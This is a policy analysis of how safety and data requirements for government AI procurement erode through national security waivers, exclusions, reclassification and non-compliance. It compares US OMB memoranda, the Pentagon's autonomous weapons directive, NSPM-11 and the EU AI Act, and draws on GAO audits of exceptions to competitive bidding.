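# How Safety Requirements Erode Through National Security Waivers in AI Procurement

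## What a national security waiver is, and the other ways around a requirement

Governments buy much of their artificial intelligence from private companies, and they increasingly attach conditions, such as a test before use, an assessment of whom the system might harm, and limits on what the vendor may do with government data. Nearly all such rules let officials set the conditions aside for national security or an agency's mission needs. A waiver is a named official's decision that an agency need not meet a requirement that applies to a particular purchase or system. A national security waiver is one that rests on either of those grounds. Armed forces and purchasing offices have waived other kinds of rules for decades, but waivers of AI rules are new. The main American rules, which are the best documented, took their present form in April 2025.

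A formal waiver is only one of the ways a requirement can stop applying, and a small purchase by US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), shows the others. In February 2026 CBP arranged to buy 15 licences for software from Clearview AI. A user uploads a photograph of a face, and the software returns possible matches from more than 60 billion images that the company has gathered from the public internet. The licences cost $225,000 for one year, according to Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations*. They are for intelligence staff who look for dangerous travellers, and CBP had been piloting the software since 2025, according to FedScoop's *CBP to strengthen ‘tactical targeting,’ ‘counter-network analysis’ with Clearview AI*.

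### From stated need to use

A government purchase begins with a stated need. Officials turn the need into requirements, study the market, invite offers, choose a vendor and sign a contract. Then they put the product into use and monitor it until the contract closes. Safety requirements apply at several of these stages. For US agencies, most of them come from two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues management rules to the rest of government. Its director, Russell Vought, signed both on 3 April 2025.

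One of the two, Vought's (2025) *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, covers buying. It told agencies to convene a team from several offices at the start, list the system's foreseeable uses and make a first judgement on whether any of them is "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The contract must bar the vendor from training commercial models on the agency's non-public data without consent. Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction* highlights that vendors should also give agencies enough access and time to test the product independently. These terms apply to contracts for which the agency invited offers from the end of September 2025 onwards. That is early enough to cover CBP's February contract, but not the two smaller Clearview orders that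 CBP placed in June 2025 for Border Patrol sectors in Spokane and Yuma.

The heavier obligations apply when agencies use AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) required agencies to apply minimum practices to every high-impact system, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment reviewed by someone outside the development team, monitoring, operator training, human oversight and a way for affected people to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply, after which they had to stop using any high-impact system that fell short.

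CBP's contract also bars Clearview from processing sensitive information on its systems until it holds an authority to operate, which is a formal security approval. Clearview must also help with a privacy threshold analysis, the short form DHS uses to decide whether a tool needs a full privacy impact assessment. Biometric Update knew of no published assessment for CBP's use of the tool, but DHS may still have reviewed it, because the department does not normally publish threshold analyses. By contrast, the Department of the Interior's *Adapted Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) for Clearview is public and has boxes ticked for names, physical characteristics and facial recognition data.

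### Where a requirement can fall away

If CBP decided that its Clearview licences were part of a national security system, neither memorandum would apply to them. An exclusion is a clause that puts a whole category outside a rule, so nobody has to decide individual cases. Vought excluded any AI that works as a component of a national security system. The legal definition, given in the glossary entry *national security system* from NIST, the federal standards institute, covers systems whose use involves intelligence activities, cryptology, military command or weapons. It leaves out routine business such as payroll.

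Face-matching software can fall on either side of that line. Army special operations forces also use Clearview, and Biometric Update's *US Army renews Clearview AI facial recognition contract for special operations* describes a five-seat licence that may run for four years. A direct military purpose is easy to claim there, but less obvious for CBP, whose licences go to an intelligence division that screens passengers. The agency that runs the system makes this judgement itself, and it doesn't have to justify skipping tests, because the rule never applied. The decision also leaves almost no public trace, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) excludes national security systems from the inventory of AI uses that agencies must publish each year. CBP's Clearview pilot does appear in the DHS inventory, so the department evidently did not treat it as excluded.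 Excluded systems are still subject to other policies, such as the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, but those policies have their own exceptions.

Reclassification means moving a system into a category to which the requirement does not apply, such as from "high-impact" to "not high-impact". The rule still covers the system, but the safeguards for the original category no longer apply. For example, agencies must presume that biometric identification in law enforcement is high-impact. An official can rebut that presumption by stating in writing that the output is not a principal basis for any significant decision. The statement goes to the Chief AI Officer, who oversees the agency's use of AI.

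In describing its pilot, CBP states that it takes no enforcement action "based solely on the leads generated by this tool", language that would suit such a notice. But "solely" is the wrong test, since a lead can be one principal basis among several. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reads "a principal basis" as covering any important factor in a decision. Kupor (2026), advising agencies as head of the federal personnel office in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, wrote that human review does not by itself take a system out of the high-impact category, but that an official who independently examines the evidence and reaches a decision on it can. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls the department's reliance on human review a fallacy. The written notice goes to the Chief AI Officer, OMB can ask to see it,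 and the agency must publish a summary. By January 2026, DHS had used this route for 46 active tools and had accepted 51 as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*.

An exception is a reason, written into a rule, for which officials may depart from it. Officials who use one usually write a justification, a document that states the facts and the legal ground. US agencies must normally let companies compete for a contract, but CBP relied on an exception before it had bought anything. DHS's *Facial Recognition Software Licenses* (2026), a notice of 10 February, announced that CBP meant to negotiate with Clearview alone and gave rivals a week to come forward. The Army's contracting office wrote a justification for its own renewal, saying that no other product met the command's needs.

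The AI rules contain an exception that closely fits this purchase. A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt from the minimum practices if the Chief AI Officer certifies it, although the agency should still apply them where practicable. The agency must keep a central record of the certification, but the memorandum does not specifically require the agency to publish it. It is debatable whether CBP's use is still a pilot. The 2026 contract requires Clearview to report every month who logged in and how many searches they ran, which Biometric Update took as a sign of a structured deployment rather than an experiment.

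The department needs a waiver only if none of this applies, because the tool is then high-impact and the safeguards are binding. Its Chief AI Officer could decide, for example, that CBP need not offer an appeal process to the people whose faces it searches. Vought allowed a waiver if meeting the requirement would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or if it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". These two grounds are exceptions in the sense above, and the waiver is the signed decision to rely on one of them. Neither ground mentions national security, though at a border intelligence centre the second means nearly the same thing.

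A waiver requires far more documentation than any other way around a requirement. The Chief AI Officer must base it on a risk assessment of that system in its setting, cannot delegate the decision, and must certify every year that the waiver remains valid. The agency reports the waiver's scope, justification and evidence to OMB within 30 days, and publishes a summary. Even when an agency does not disclose a use to the public, OMB requires it to publish how many requirements it has waived for each such use.

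A class waiver is one approval that covers many purchases or systems. US contracting offices call the document a class justification. The AI memorandum ties each waiver to a specific application or component, so DHS could not exempt all its face-matching tools from testing with one waiver. Where a rule permits class waivers, the number of waivers is a poor guide to the number of systems covered, because one document may cover a single purchase or thousands.

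An agency can also use a system without meeting the requirement. Nobody signs anything, and the record is whatever the agency reports about itself. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), CBP's sister agency, has used another face-matching app since 20 May 2025. At the start of 2026, DHS's inventory entry *Mobile Fortify* listed the testing, impact assessment, independent review and appeal process as "in-progress". ICE was within the rules because the April deadline had not passed, but after that date the same entry would have described a breach.

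Some tools never appear in the inventory. According to freedom-of-information lawsuit records cited by Lawfare, ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public list included 23. ICE may have lawfully omitted some of the missing tools, but outsiders cannot tell which.

### Effective coverage

These routes have the same effect on the person in front of the camera, so it makes sense to count them together. Effective coverage is the share of the systems rule-makers meant to reach that in fact meet the requirements. Erosion is a fall in that share, and it can happen while the text of the rule stays the same. Four rates determine it:

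coverage = (1 − excluded) × (1 − reclassified) × (1 − waived) × (share of the remainder that complies)

Each rate applies to the systems left after the earlier steps. Exceptions such as the one for pilots can be added as further factors. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic for 100 systems.

| Route | Invented rate | Systems lost | Systems left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 30% | 30 | 70 |
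| Reclassification | 20% | 14 | 56 |
| Waiver | 2% | 1.1 | 54.9 |
| Use without compliance | 20% | 11 | 43.9 |

About 44% of the systems end up covered. Waivers account for roughly one of the 56 systems lost out of every 100, so an auditor who counted only formal waivers would miss nearly all of the loss. Abolishing waivers would raise coverage by less than one percentage point, to 44.8%. If officials responded by reclassifying 22% of the systems in scope instead of 20%, coverage would be 43.7%, slightly lower than with waivers in place.

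The formula should count only mistaken or evasive reclassifications, because the rule was never meant to cover tools that have no significant effect on anyone. Identifying them means reading each justification. The formula also gives every system equal weight, whether it searches faces at the border or sorts forms, and it treats a waiver of one safeguard as the loss of all of them. A fuller measure would weight systems by the harm they could do and count the safeguards separately.

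The rates also differ in how visible they are. Waivers leave the best record, though they do the least damage in the invented case. The inventories show reclassifications and self-reported compliance, but exclusions hardly appear anywhere. OMB's instructions excuse the Defense Department from the inventory but not from reporting waivers, so the public could learn how many requirements the department had waived without learning how many systems it runs.

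### Why rules have waivers

The plainest reason for a waiver is urgency. Until it retired the system in 2026, the Coast Guard had an AI system that detected people in distress in the water, and DHS classed it as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. If the Coast Guard had been a month late with the impact assessment, a strict rule would have required it to switch the system off until the assessment was done, and someone might have died as a result. The first of the two waiver grounds, that compliance would raise the overall risk, fits that case.

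Rules also sometimes fit badly because rule-makers write them for the systems they can picture, and agencies then buy different ones. Vought requires human oversight of high-impact AI, but conceded in a footnote that an automatic safety mechanism may have to act before any person could approve it. Rule-makers can't foresee every such case, and a waiver deals with the ones they miss without rewriting the rule for everyone.

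The other argument is that waivers help the rule survive, because an agency with a pressing need and no lawful way around a requirement will lobby for repeal or carry on regardless. There is pressure for lighter rules. The administration promised in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the two memoranda that accountability for AI would follow the existing process for government IT "instead of creating new layers of approvals". On this view, a waiver gives up one requirement for one system and puts a name, a reason and a date on file for an overseer to check, which quiet non-compliance does not.

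That defence is reasonable, but it assumes that officials who want to avoid a requirement will use a waiver. Under current American rules, a waiver is the most laborious way to do this, because it requires a risk assessment, a personal decision, a report and yearly renewal, while reclassification takes a written notice. An official in a hurry who can plausibly claim that a person reviews the output has good reason to reclassify instead. A low number of waivers is therefore as consistent with heavy reclassification as with good compliance.

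## What the waiver clauses in AI safety and data rules say

A waiver clause has to specify who may set the requirement aside, on what grounds, for how long, and who must be told. The clauses that now cover AI differ widely on these points. OMB memorandum M-25-21 on the use of AI, which Vought signed in April 2025, contains the clause for US civilian agencies. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, has another for weapons that select their own targets. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 5 June known as NSPM-11, lets agencies keep a vendor that they would otherwise have to drop. The EU's AI Act lets national authorities allow a high-risk system into use before it has completed the required check, called a conformity assessment.

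| What officials may waive | Ground | Who signs | Time limit | Who receives a report | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum practices for high-impact AI (Vought) | Compliance would raise overall risk to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations | Chief AI Officer, who cannot delegate | None, but yearly certification | OMB, within 30 days | Summary of each waiver |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons (Department of Defense) | "Urgent military need" | Deputy Secretary of Defense | None | Defence committees in Congress, within 30 days, under a separate statute | None required |
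| Duty to drop certain vendors (White House) | The relationship is necessary for national security | Not specified; the agency head sets up the process | One year | Two White House advisers, within 30 days, from the agency head in person | None required |
| Conformity assessment (EU AI Act) | Exceptional reasons, including public security and protection of life | National market surveillance authority | Limited period, while the assessment goes on | European Commission and other member states | None required |

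A waiver clause that looks strict in a table like this can matter little if officials have an easier way around the rule or the rule is no longer in force. Both have happened in the United States since 2024.

### The civilian clause in 2024 and 2025

Shalanda Young, OMB's director under President Biden, wrote the civilian clause. It first appeared in M-24-10, the March 2024 memorandum that set government-wide safeguards for agencies' use of AI. Vought complained of "bureaucratic bottlenecks" when he rescinded that memorandum a year later, but he kept the waiver clause almost word for word, including the signature, the 30-day report to OMB and the two grounds for a waiver.

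Vought loosened the provisions around the waiver clause. Under Young, only the Chief AI Officer could decide that a system on the list of presumed cases did not meet the definition. The officer had to base that decision on a risk assessment and report it to OMB within 30 days, as with a waiver. Vought lets another official decide and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. He also added an exemption for limited pilots. An agency that wants to avoid a safeguard therefore faces about as much paperwork for a waiver as it did in 2024, but much less for these alternatives.

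An officer who signs a waiver on the ground that a safeguard would increase risk "overall" has to compare the expected harm with and without it, and an outsider who reads the file can check that comparison, at least roughly. The operational ground is harder to check. Vought defines 19 terms at the end of the memorandum, including "model weight" and "customer experience", but does not define a critical operation or an unacceptable impediment. He also does not require the officer to consider lesser remedies, such as meeting the requirement a month late.

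Chief AI Officers, who sign the waivers, know their agencies' systems, but Vought also expects them to "champion" their agencies' AI goals. The same person therefore decides whether to waive a safeguard and is responsible for getting AI into use. Large agencies must also have an AI governance board with members from the legal, privacy and civil rights offices, but the board has no vote on waivers. The officer need only act "in coordination with other relevant officials".

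The one internal check is that the impact assessment should mention any relevant waivers, so its independent reviewer can see them. But the clause also allows the officer to waive the impact assessment itself, which removes that check.

Agencies must publish a summary of every waiver "to the extent consistent with law and governmentwide policy", and an agency with no waivers must say so. An agency that publishes nothing is in breach, so failures to report are easier to spot than under the other American clauses. However, Vought states in a footnote that the memorandum creates no rights or obligations for the public. Someone affected by a waiver, such as a traveller whom an untested system misidentified, would have to sue under another law.

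Intelligence agencies don't need a waiver, because Vought encourages them to follow the minimum practices but does not require it, even for AI outside national security systems.

### Limits on what vendors may do with government data

Vought dealt with vendors' use of data mainly in M-25-22, his April 2025 memorandum on buying AI. It bans vendors from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data unless the agency consents. His memorandum on using AI likewise recommends that vendors not train on the data "without express permission from the agency".

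Permission is in effect a waiver, and a much easier one to get. Vought does not say in that passage which official may give it, on what ground or for how long, and the agency does not have to tell anyone outside it. An officer who wants to skip a single test must write a risk assessment and tell OMB, but a contracting official may need only a sentence in the contract to let a company train its product on years of case files.

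The lighter treatment is reasonable for data such as equipment logs. The agency owns the data, a model trained on them may serve it better, and it can judge a deal over its own property. The case is weaker for tax, health or immigration records, because the people described in them have no say in the deal.

The procurement memorandum also excludes national security systems, so an agency that places a system in that category removes both the data clause and the testing rules. Other contract and classification law still binds the vendor.

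Agencies are also poorly placed to learn from one another's contracts. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed how selected agencies were buying AI under OMB's April 2025 guidance. It found that they were not yet systematically collecting lessons from those purchases, although OMB wants agencies to share what they learn through a common online repository.

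The E-Government Act of 2002, unlike the AI memoranda, separates the duty to assess a technology from the duty to publish the assessment. It requires federal agencies to write a privacy impact assessment before they build or buy technology that handles information about identifiable people, and to publish it where practicable. An agency may waive publication for security reasons or to protect sensitive contents, but it must still do the assessment. National security systems are exempt from that part of the act, so it requires neither assessment nor publication for them.

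A publication waiver keeps a safeguard in place but hides it from the public, while an exclusion removes the safeguard. Much of the argument for national security exceptions is about secrecy, such as the need to hide what a system can do or whom it monitors, and a publication waiver would meet that need.

### National security systems since 2024

For about a year and a half, American rules also had safeguards, and a waiver clause, for AI in national security systems. President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in a public database of AI laws, describes it as setting up governance frameworks for responsible use. The companion framework banned some uses, such as removing humans from actions critical to a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. It required minimum practices for other high-impact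 uses, but an agency's Chief AI Officer could waive them. The grounds for a waiver were close to Young's, but also covered cases where compliance would do exceptionally grave damage to national security.

Officials could therefore meet urgent needs within the rules, but the Trump administration objected to the rules themselves. The White House opened NSPM-11 by blaming earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption and for dependence on single vendors. It rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which removed the waiver clause along with the practices it applied to. An official can now use an AI system in this category without running the framework's tests or signing anything, unless another policy requires it.

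Vought's memorandum refers agencies to the Pentagon's 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway and to ethics principles for the intelligence agencies. In October 2026, GAO reported that 29 of the Pathway's 64 planned efforts were unfinished as of April (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts, and its working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials told the auditors that other work had taken priority, including guidance on generative AI. Delays caused by staff shortages or competing priorities can affect a system much as a waiver would, but nobody has to justify or report them.

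In NSPM-11, the White House requires testing and evaluation to make sure that AI systems are reliable and secure, and that their use respects civil liberties and privacy law. It left the working rules to a later policy on AI in national security systems. OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, had 90 days, until about 3 September 2026, to issue that policy. The rules were to match the civilian rules as far as possible, "to the extent appropriate".

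If the policy follows that instruction closely, it could bring back a Chief AI Officer's waiver much like the one the White House abolished in June. The memorandum does not require the two bodies to publish the policy and also provides for a classified annex, so agencies may be working under waiver terms that the public cannot read. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy advocacy group EPIC accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The text of the governance policy would be a better test of that charge than the memorandum's general language.

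### The Pentagon's power to remove barriers

Five months earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 had set up a Barrier Removal Board at the Pentagon that can waive requirements not set by statute. The department reasoned that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, quotes that line and says the strategy "seemingly prized speed above all else".

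The department has a point about delay. A soldier without a working countermeasure to a drone attack faces a risk that no test report will show, and a rule written for slow, expensive weapons may not suit software. A central board can also change a rule that holds up twenty programmes, which an official who deals with only one cannot easily do.

Vought requires Chief AI Officers to ask whether a safeguard would do more harm than good in one system, but a board with this mandate starts by treating the safeguard as an obstacle and asks whether it can be removed. Much of what protects people from faulty military AI systems is not set by statute and so at least arguably falls within the board's authority, including the Responsible AI Pathway and the department's own testing instructions. Directive 3000.09 is also departmental policy, but it gives the Deputy Secretary the power to waive its senior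 review, and the board would have to overcome that provision.

Requirements that Congress has written into law are safer, but they also have gaps. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets policy for the armed forces, orders a Pentagon team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027. The department must then assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues report that "major" covers only systems that have at least 500 users a year inside the department and are no longer in research or testing. A targeting model with forty expert users would fall below that threshold and escape assessment without a waiver. They point out that the most powerful systems may be the ones that few people can use.

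Congress also set no minimum performance for the models, so the statute protects the framework's existence better than its contents. The team writes the standards, which makes them departmental policy that the board could argue it may waive.

The January strategy also changed contracts, and vendors must now let the department put their models to "any lawful use", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Some companies had written safety limits into their contracts that bound the government even where its own rules allowed more. Anthropic, an AI developer, refused changes that would have removed its bans on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon took what the magazine calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

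### A waiver for vendors with a firm end date

NSPM-11 turned that dispute into general policy. It requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One policy is that no company may be able to disable, degrade or materially alter an AI system the armed forces rely on without the government's approval. The White House added a waiver for relationships that national security requires. Breaking Defense interpreted the waiver as a way for the National Security Agency to keep using Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, while the rest of government moved away from the company.

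This is the tightest time limit in the American clauses. An exception must have a defined duration of no more than one year and come with risk mitigation and "enhanced oversight". The agency head must report it in writing, "without designee", to the president's national security and science advisers within 30 days. However, the agency head does not have to be the one who grants the exception, and the White House did not say whether an agency may grant the same vendor a second year.

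The safety waivers have no equivalent to the NSPM-11 rule that the exception ends unless somebody acts. A Chief AI Officer must certify each civilian waiver every year, but Vought does not say that a waiver lapses if the officer fails to do so. The agency is then in breach, but the system keeps running without the safeguard. The directive sets no end date for the Deputy Secretary's waiver for autonomous weapons. However, only the civilian clause requires agencies to tell the public what they have waived.

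Drafting may explain part of the difference, because a contract has an end date and a vendor is easy to identify, whereas nobody can say in advance how long an urgent military need will last. But a waiver for a missed test could be limited to "one year, renewable" as easily as a waiver for a disfavoured supplier. The White House set a hard limit on exceptions that weaken the government's control over its vendors, while officials have so far accepted softer terms for exceptions that weaken safeguards on the government's own conduct.

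### Autonomous weapons

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version took effect in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires both kinds to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each shot.

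Autonomous weapons normally need senior approval twice. Before formal development, two under secretaries (for policy and for research) and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the design. Before fielding, meaning operational use, the acquisition under secretary takes the place of the research one. At that point the three officials have to verify that:

- testing has assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy's countermeasures;
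- operators can understand its controls and shut functions off;
- engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves;
- lawyers have completed a legal review.

The one-sentence waiver clause lets any of the four officials who take part in these reviews ask the Deputy Secretary to waive them in cases of "urgent military need". A military service can't apply directly and must persuade one of the four to ask. Because the Deputy Secretary outranks the reviewers, this is a stronger form of escalation than the civilian clause has. But the directive doesn't require a written risk assessment, set an end date for the waiver, or require the department to revisit the decision once the emergency has passed.

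The waiver removes only the senior review. The directive's testing rules are in a separate section and, on paper, still apply to the service that builds the weapon. But officials outside the service use the review to check whether the tests took place and what they found. After a waiver, they rely mainly on the service's own word. In a real emergency, the tests are also likely to take most of the time, so an official who wants the weapon next month has a strong reason to want faster tests as well as faster approval.

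Many weapons never need a waiver because the directive exempts four groups from senior review: semi-autonomous weapons, supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against incoming attack, supervised systems that defend drones and other uncrewed craft, and non-lethal systems that act on objects without physical force. The defensive exemptions cover only systems that target objects, not people. These exemptions are reasonable because there is no time for a committee to decide when a gun has to stop a salvo of missiles, and navies have used such weapons for decades.

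Programme officials decide whether a weapon fits one of these groups. The acquisition under secretary must ensure that the department's guidance requires them to document that decision before development and again before fielding, but no senior official has to approve it. A working group advises on request. The directive also does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed platforms or mines. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that it does not cover early science and technology work and "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

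Congress has added the reporting that the directive lacks. Basumallik and colleagues trace three steps in successive defence acts:

- The fiscal 2024 act made the department brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.
- The 2025 act required annual reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those with waivers.
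- Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires written notice of each waiver within 30 days.

The section 1061 notice must give the reasons, the weapon and the expected duration. It must be unclassified, but nobody has to publish it. The department may add a classified annex.

This narrows the gap with the civilian clause, and in one respect goes further, since the notice goes to legislators while a Chief AI Officer reports to another part of the executive branch. The department must state how long it expects a waiver to last, but Basumallik and colleagues note that it has no duty to tell the committees if the waiver runs past that date, and they suggest that Congress add one. They also warn that a waiver from an earlier year might not appear in the annual reports.

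### An overdue update and an unfinished bill

The president gave Hegseth 90 days from 5 June 2026, until about 3 September, to update the directive, and told him to review it every year after that. The Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by early December, though the committees may have been briefed on an unpublished change. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a four-star command to field drones across the armed forces, with first operations by October 2027. The milestones it lists include a commander and new buying powers, but no revised directive.

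In the update, the definitions may matter more than the waiver sentence. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the directive's levels of autonomy shaped the Pentagon's dispute with AI companies in February. Those levels also determine which weapons need a review. If the department counted a drone as semi-autonomous whenever an operator chose the area it searches, rather than the target it strikes, many weapons would need neither a review nor a waiver, and there would be no section 1061 notices about them.

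Congress could still settle some of this in the defence act for fiscal 2027. By mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its version, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Members were still negotiating in early December, so there is no final text on autonomous weapons or waivers.

According to a July analysis by Basumallik and colleagues, the House draft would give the department a year to update its policy and would require procedures that identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. The Senate committee's draft would write much of the policy into law, with a firmer minimum and the same standard of appropriate human judgment. It does not deal directly with the waiver.

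That omission could have a large effect because the Deputy Secretary's waiver covers only the department's own policy. If Congress required the reviews by statute and provided no waiver, neither the Deputy Secretary nor the Barrier Removal Board could lift them. Supporters of a strong rule might welcome that until an emergency forced the department to choose between delay and breaking the law. Congressional Democrats, by contrast, suspect that the administration wants to weaken safety protocols and human input, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A statute with its own narrow waiver would address both concerns better than one that left the question to lawyers.

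### The European design

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, each government has considerable say over what counts as national security.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. The act's preamble explains that if a police force or civilian agency later uses a military system, even temporarily, the act applies to that use. A system with both military and civilian purposes comes under the act from the start. A face-matching tool shared by soldiers and border officers would therefore be covered, at least for the officers' work. By contrast, an American agency can keep a system outside OMB's rules if its use involves intelligence activities, even if the system also has other uses.

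Article 46 of the act provides what Americans would call a waiver. A national market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on sale, may allow a specific high-risk system to be used before its conformity assessment is complete. It may do so only for exceptional reasons, to protect public security, life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. The permission lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues, and the vendor must finish the assessment without undue delay.

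This differs from every American clause in two ways. First, a regulator decides, rather than the agency that wants the system. For most police and migration uses, that regulator is the data protection authority or an equally independent body. Second, the regulator may grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the act's substantive requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight. The permission lets a vendor finish the formal proof late, whereas a Chief AI Officer can excuse an agency from the safeguard itself.

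The contrast is smaller in practice than on paper. Vendors assess the conformity of most high-risk systems themselves, so the derogation often delays the vendor's own paperwork. A regulator who must judge a system's compliance during an emergency will also depend heavily on information the vendor provides.

The authority that grants a waiver must tell the Commission and the other member states about it, and they have 15 days to object. It may withhold sensitive operational data about police work. The public may learn little, because police and migration systems are also listed in a non-public part of the EU's register.

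The act also lets police or civil protection authorities use a system and ask for permission during or after the event if they face an imminent threat to life or another exceptional threat to public security. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced. None of the American clauses covers results an agency obtained under a waiver it should not have had.

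## Audits of exceptions to competitive bidding

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 made open competition the normal way for US agencies to buy, and listed seven grounds for exceptions, including national security and urgency. Officials had been signing these exceptions for forty years before OMB wrote its first waiver clause for AI. GAO has checked how officials use them by reviewing contract files as well as spending totals.

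Officials might take more care over waiving an AI safety test than over skipping competition. An agency that skips competition usually risks overpaying, while one that skips a test may use an unreliable system on people. But competition also has better safeguards. A company that loses the chance to bid has money at stake and can protest to GAO, which rules on such disputes. Few people outside an agency have a comparable reason to notice a missing AI test. If exceptions to competition went wrong despite those safeguards, AI waivers could go wrong in the same way.

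### The seven exceptions and who approves them

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, lets an agency limit competition in seven situations:

- only one responsible source can meet the need;
- the need is of "unusual and compelling urgency";
- the agency wants to preserve industrial capacity for mobilisation, or needs a research capability or expert services;
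- an international agreement rules out open bidding;
- a statute authorises or requires another method;
- open bidding would disclose needs that the agency must keep secret for national security;
- limiting competition is in the public interest.

According to GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2012), agencies can use the national security exception to competitive bidding only if disclosing what they need would compromise national security. Work does not qualify merely because it is classified. Officials must still ask as many firms for offers as they practicably can, although they may end up dealing with only one.

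GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2014) describes the limits on the urgency exception. Delay must threaten the government with serious injury, financial or otherwise, and officials may not use the exception to make up for their own lack of planning. The contract may not exceed a year unless the agency head or a delegate finds that exceptional circumstances apply. Vought's operational ground for AI waivers is much looser.

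An official who uses an exception normally writes a justification with at least 12 elements. Several identify the purchase, its value and the legal ground for the exception. The official must also explain why the contractor or the nature of the purchase calls for the exception, how the official looked for other firms, what market research found (or why nobody did any), and why the price is fair. The justification must list the firms that expressed an interest in writing, describe what the agency might do to remove barriers to competition before it next buys the same thing, and include the official's certification that the document is accurate.

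The estimated value of the contract determines who approves the justification. These were the levels in 2014:

| Estimated value | Approving official |
|---|---|
| Up to $650,000 | Contracting officer |
| Over $650,000, up to $12.5 million | Competition advocate, whose job is to promote competition |
| Over $12.5 million, up to $62.5 million ($85.5 million for the Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard) | Head of the purchasing organisation |
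| Above that | The agency's senior procurement executive |

Small purchases are exempt from nearly all of this. Below a threshold that was generally $150,000 in 2014 and that Congress raised to $250,000 in 2017, a contracting officer only has to record why competition was not feasible. CBP's Clearview licences cost $225,000. Increasing scrutiny with price suits a rule about money, but it would work badly for AI safeguards, since a cheap licence can allow searches of billions of faces.

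Who approves a class justification depends on its estimated total value. Once it is approved, a local contracting office can award each contract that falls within the justification's scope and dollar limit. Class justifications are allowed on every ground except public interest.

### How often officials cite national security

Congress ordered the 2012 audit. GAO analysed about 11,300 contract actions that the Army, Navy and Air Force had recorded under the national security exception in fiscal years 2007 to 2010. The auditors then read 27 military contract files, which covered about 27% of the money, and five files from the Pentagon's intelligence agencies.

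Over those four years the Defense Department committed nearly $1.5 trillion to contracts, and it awarded 41% of that, or $606.3 billion, without full and open competition. GAO broke the spending down by exception:

| Exception | Spending | Share of spending without full competition |
|---|---|---|
| Only one responsible source | $448.6 billion | 74% |
| Authorised or required by statute | $70.5 billion | 12% |
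| Industrial mobilisation, research or expert services | $29.6 billion | 5% |
| International agreement | $21.3 billion | 4% |
| Urgency | $20.3 billion | 3% |
| National security | $13.2 billion | 2% |
| Public interest | $0.4 billion | Under 0.1% |

The defence department seldom cited national security to avoid competitive bidding. Far more often, it said that only one firm could do the work, which is frequently true of weapons because the manufacturer owns the technical data. Counting only the national security exceptions would have missed about 98% of the money that bypassed the competition rule. Agencies can similarly choose among several ways around AI clauses.

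The Air Force accounted for 73% of the spending under the exception but only 18% of the department's contract spending. Nearly all of its share came from a single command. The Army and Navy also run secret programmes, so the gap probably comes partly from office habits as well as from the work itself.

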